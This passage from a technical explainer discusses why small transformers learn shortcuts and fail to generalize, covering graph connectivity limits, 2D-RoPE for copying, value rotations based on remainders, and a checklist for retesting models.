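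The shortcut behind these failures relies on a node's degree, the number of edges it has. In a random graph, two nodes with high degrees usually both belong to the largest connected part, so their degrees are a good sign that a path exists between them. In the two cliques, every node has nine edges, but no path leads from one clique to the other. In the two chains, nearly all nodes have two edges, so a node's degree does not indicate which chain it belongs to.

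The design can do better than this. Ye and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve connectivity for every graph whose diameter is at most

3ᴸ

The diameter here is the greatest distance between any two connected nodes, measured along the shortest path. The limit triples with each layer because attention multiplies three copies of what the network has computed so far, one each for the queries, keys and values. The first layer can therefore reach A³ and the second A⁹. They also prove that an L-layer network of this kind with no negative weights must fail on some graph of diameter 3ᴸ + 1. In their experiments, networks with two and three layers were reliable only up to distances of 9 and 27, respectively, and an ordinary two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9.

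A chain of ten nodes has a diameter of 9, the most a two-layer network can handle, so two layers are enough for the test the networks failed. Ye and colleagues trace the failure to training graphs whose diameter exceeds this limit. If two connected nodes are 12 edges apart, a two-layer network cannot find the path, but the correct answer is still "connected". The network can get closer to that answer only by relying more on node degrees.

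Their analysis splits the weights into a part that multiplies the table and a part that uses degrees. Let φ be the probability that the network gives to "connected" for a pair of nodes, and let D be the amount by which a stronger degree part would raise that pair's score. Training weakens the degree part when

sum of D over unconnected pairs > sum of D · (1 − φ)/φ over connected pairs

and strengthens it when the inequality is reversed. A connected pair that the network has already recognised, with φ = 0.99, has a factor of only about 0.01. A connected pair out of reach, with φ = 0.01, has a factor of 99, so it can outweigh 99 unconnected pairs with the same D.

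To fix this, Ye and colleagues removed the hardest graphs from training. When they trained a one-layer network only on graphs with a diameter of at most 3, nearly all of its weight went to the part that multiplies the table. Ordinary two-layer transformers trained on graphs with a diameter of at most 9 learned to solve the two chains and also did better on the two cliques.

Removing too many graphs was also harmful. One-layer networks trained on graphs with diameters up to 2 could handle short chains but not slightly longer ones, while those trained on diameters up to 4 had trouble with both. The best limit was 3, which is the distance one layer can reach. Training on graphs with too small a diameter may also explain why adding layers did not help in the first experiment. Three layers can reach a distance of 27, but a graph with 20 nodes has a diameter of at most 19, so no training graph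 required the full reach. The limit does not have to be strict, since networks still solved the two chains when a small share of the training graphs had diameters beyond their reach.

Restricted training does not meet the original specification either, because a two-layer network that has learned the table method solves the problem only for graphs of diameter 9 or less. For nodes 12 edges apart, it will presumably output "not connected", where the shortcut might have given the right answer. The tester should report results separately for each diameter, because accuracy on random graphs could fall even though the network has learned a better method.

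### Giving each token a row and a column

A developer can also change the design to make the general algorithm easier to learn. Copying was difficult because the distance from each letter to its copy grows with the length of the string. Wen and colleagues' 2D-RoPE removes this dependence by giving every token two positions. The row number increases after each line break, and the column number starts again from 0.

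| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 | Column 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | Input | : | a | b | b | a | line break |
| Row 1 | Output | : | a | b | b | a | |

The next letter to copy is always one row up and one column to the right of the last letter written, whatever the length of the string. For example, after writing the letter in column 3, the network must copy the letter in column 4 of the row above. At the end of the copy, the same step leads to the line break, which can serve as the signal to stop. The encoding uses half of each query and key vector for the row and half for the column, so attention can pick out this fixed step directly.

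One-layer networks with 2D-RoPE, trained on strings of at most 100 symbols, copied perfectly at more than 1,000 times that length, and 12-layer networks did so at up to 100 times. In the 1.4-billion-parameter language model, 2D-RoPE raised accuracy on imbalanced strings from 26.8% to 100% at 2K and from 0% to 61.8% at 8K. The evidence for recursive strings is less clear, because Wen and colleagues report accuracies of both 87.3% and 1.8% for what appears to be the same model at 8K.

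The new design relies on the line break between input and output, which tests on longer strings don't reveal. When an asterisk replaced the line break, most of the advantage disappeared because all the tokens were in one row. A variant called Auto-2D-RoPE, which learns where rows begin, still copied longer strings in this format. Texts with several lines are also worth testing. If the input has m lines, each line of the copy is m rows below its source, so the distance again depends on the input.

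### Remainders as a record of position

Guo and colleagues rotate the value vectors in attention instead of the queries and keys, so that the result itself depends on distance. The usual rotary encoding rotates queries and keys, so it changes only the attention weights, which are of little help in a run of identical letters.

Each attention head in the first layer has a period q. The head rotates the value vector of a token at position j backwards by j steps of 360/q degrees, then rotates the result at position t forwards by t such steps, for a net rotation of t − j steps. If the head attends only to the marker at the start of the input or of the copy, the angle gives the remainder when the distance from that marker is divided by q.

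The four heads have periods 5, 7, 11 and 13.

| Distance from the marker | Remainder for 5 | Remainder for 7 | Remainder for 11 | Remainder for 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 101 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| 5,006 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After writing letter 100, the network adds one to each remainder, which gives 1, 3, 2 and 10. The second layer then looks for the input token with these four remainders, which is letter 101. If the string has only 100 letters, that token is the end-of-input marker, and the network stops. The search doesn't use the letters themselves, so repeated letters cannot disrupt it.

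By the Chinese remainder theorem, the four remainders identify a distance uniquely as long as it stays below

5 · 7 · 11 · 13 = 5,005

After that, the same combinations return, as the first and last rows of the table show.

Guo and colleagues trained three two-layer networks of this kind on a mixture of repetitive and random strings of up to 2,000 letters. Six-layer transformers with standard encodings had remained unreliable after training on the same mixture. The three two-layer networks were perfect at every tested length up to 2,000. The next table gives their average full-sequence accuracy on longer strings.

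| Strings | Lengths 2,008 to 5,000 | Length 5,008 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 98.0% | 0.35% |
| Blocks averaging 101 letters | 99.6% | 25.0% |
| One repeated letter | 99.8% | 55.6% |

The mechanism predicts this drop. In a string of 5,008 letters, the positions of the first three letters have the same remainders as those of the last three, and position 4 has the same remainders as the end marker's position. All three pairs of letters match in only one of every 17,576 random strings, on average. The measured 0.35% is one correct copy out of 288.

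If all the letters are identical, only the clash between letter 4 and the end marker can cause an error, because confusing two letters doesn't change the output. This fits the higher average, although the three networks differed widely, at 3.1%, 72.9% and 90.6%. The figure for blocks fits less well. The first and last three letters of such a string agree only about 4% of the time, so a network relying on remainders alone should not reach 25%. The networks probably have some other, weaker information about position.

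Testing more random strings of moderate length would not reveal this limit, because every distance below it has its own combination of remainders. The average scores show no sign of a collapse even at 5,000 letters, two and a half times the longest training string. Guo and colleagues tested only multiples of eight, so their results place the drop between 5,000 and 5,008. Anyone who knows the four periods can calculate the length more exactly, and by the mechanism a letter first clashes with the end marker at 5,005. Replacing the period 13 with 17 would test the explanation further, since the drop should then move to 6,545.

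### The same rotations on queries and keys

Guo and colleagues tested whether the placement of the rotations mattered by training a control that rotated queries and keys instead of values. The control had the same periods, layers and training distribution as the networks with rotated values, and it trained for longer (195,000 updates, compared with at most 158,200 for those networks). At 2,000 letters, the networks with rotated values copied every string correctly and the control copied none.

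| Strings of 2,000 letters | Letters the control got right | Expected from repeating the previous letter |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| Blocks averaging 101 letters | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| One repeated letter | 100% | 100% |

On strings of one repeated letter, this control got every letter right but never stopped at the right place. It seems to have learned little more than to repeat the previous letter, rather than learning to copy and failing only to stop. The last column shows that repeating the previous letter would give almost the same scores on all three kinds of string.

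Training found a solution with rotated values but not with rotated queries and keys. A solution with rotated queries and keys may still exist, and Guo and colleagues leave that question open. They also haven't tested rotated values in a model trained on ordinary language, where changing the value vectors might interfere with other uses of attention.

### A checklist for retesting

1. Change one thing at a time. Train the old and new versions from the same seeds on equally many examples, and give both the same test.
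2. Rerun every earlier test, including those that the old model passed, and count all failures as well as the targeted ones.
3. Generate fresh inputs of the repaired kind and remove any that occur in the new training data.
4. Leave out some values within the trained range and test them, then test values beyond it. After training on six and eight copies, test seven and nine.
5. Test at least one family of structures that is absent from training.
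6. Increase the length until the model fails. If the design implies a limit, calculate it and test every length just below and just above it.
7. Change the format, such as the separator, the number of lines or the markers around the input.
8. Train at least five networks from different seeds and report all the results. Even a small change in the scale of the starting weights decided which sorting procedure a network learned.
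9. Compare partial scores with those of a trivial rule, such as repeating the previous letter.
10. Run every input if the domain is small enough. Otherwise, repeat the search for counterexamples on the new model, because its failures may be in different places.
11. If the model has other uses, test those too. With 2D-RoPE, the average score on common-sense questions rose from 45.9% to 46.8% in Wen and colleagues' largest model but fell from 41.4% to 40.4% in their smallest.
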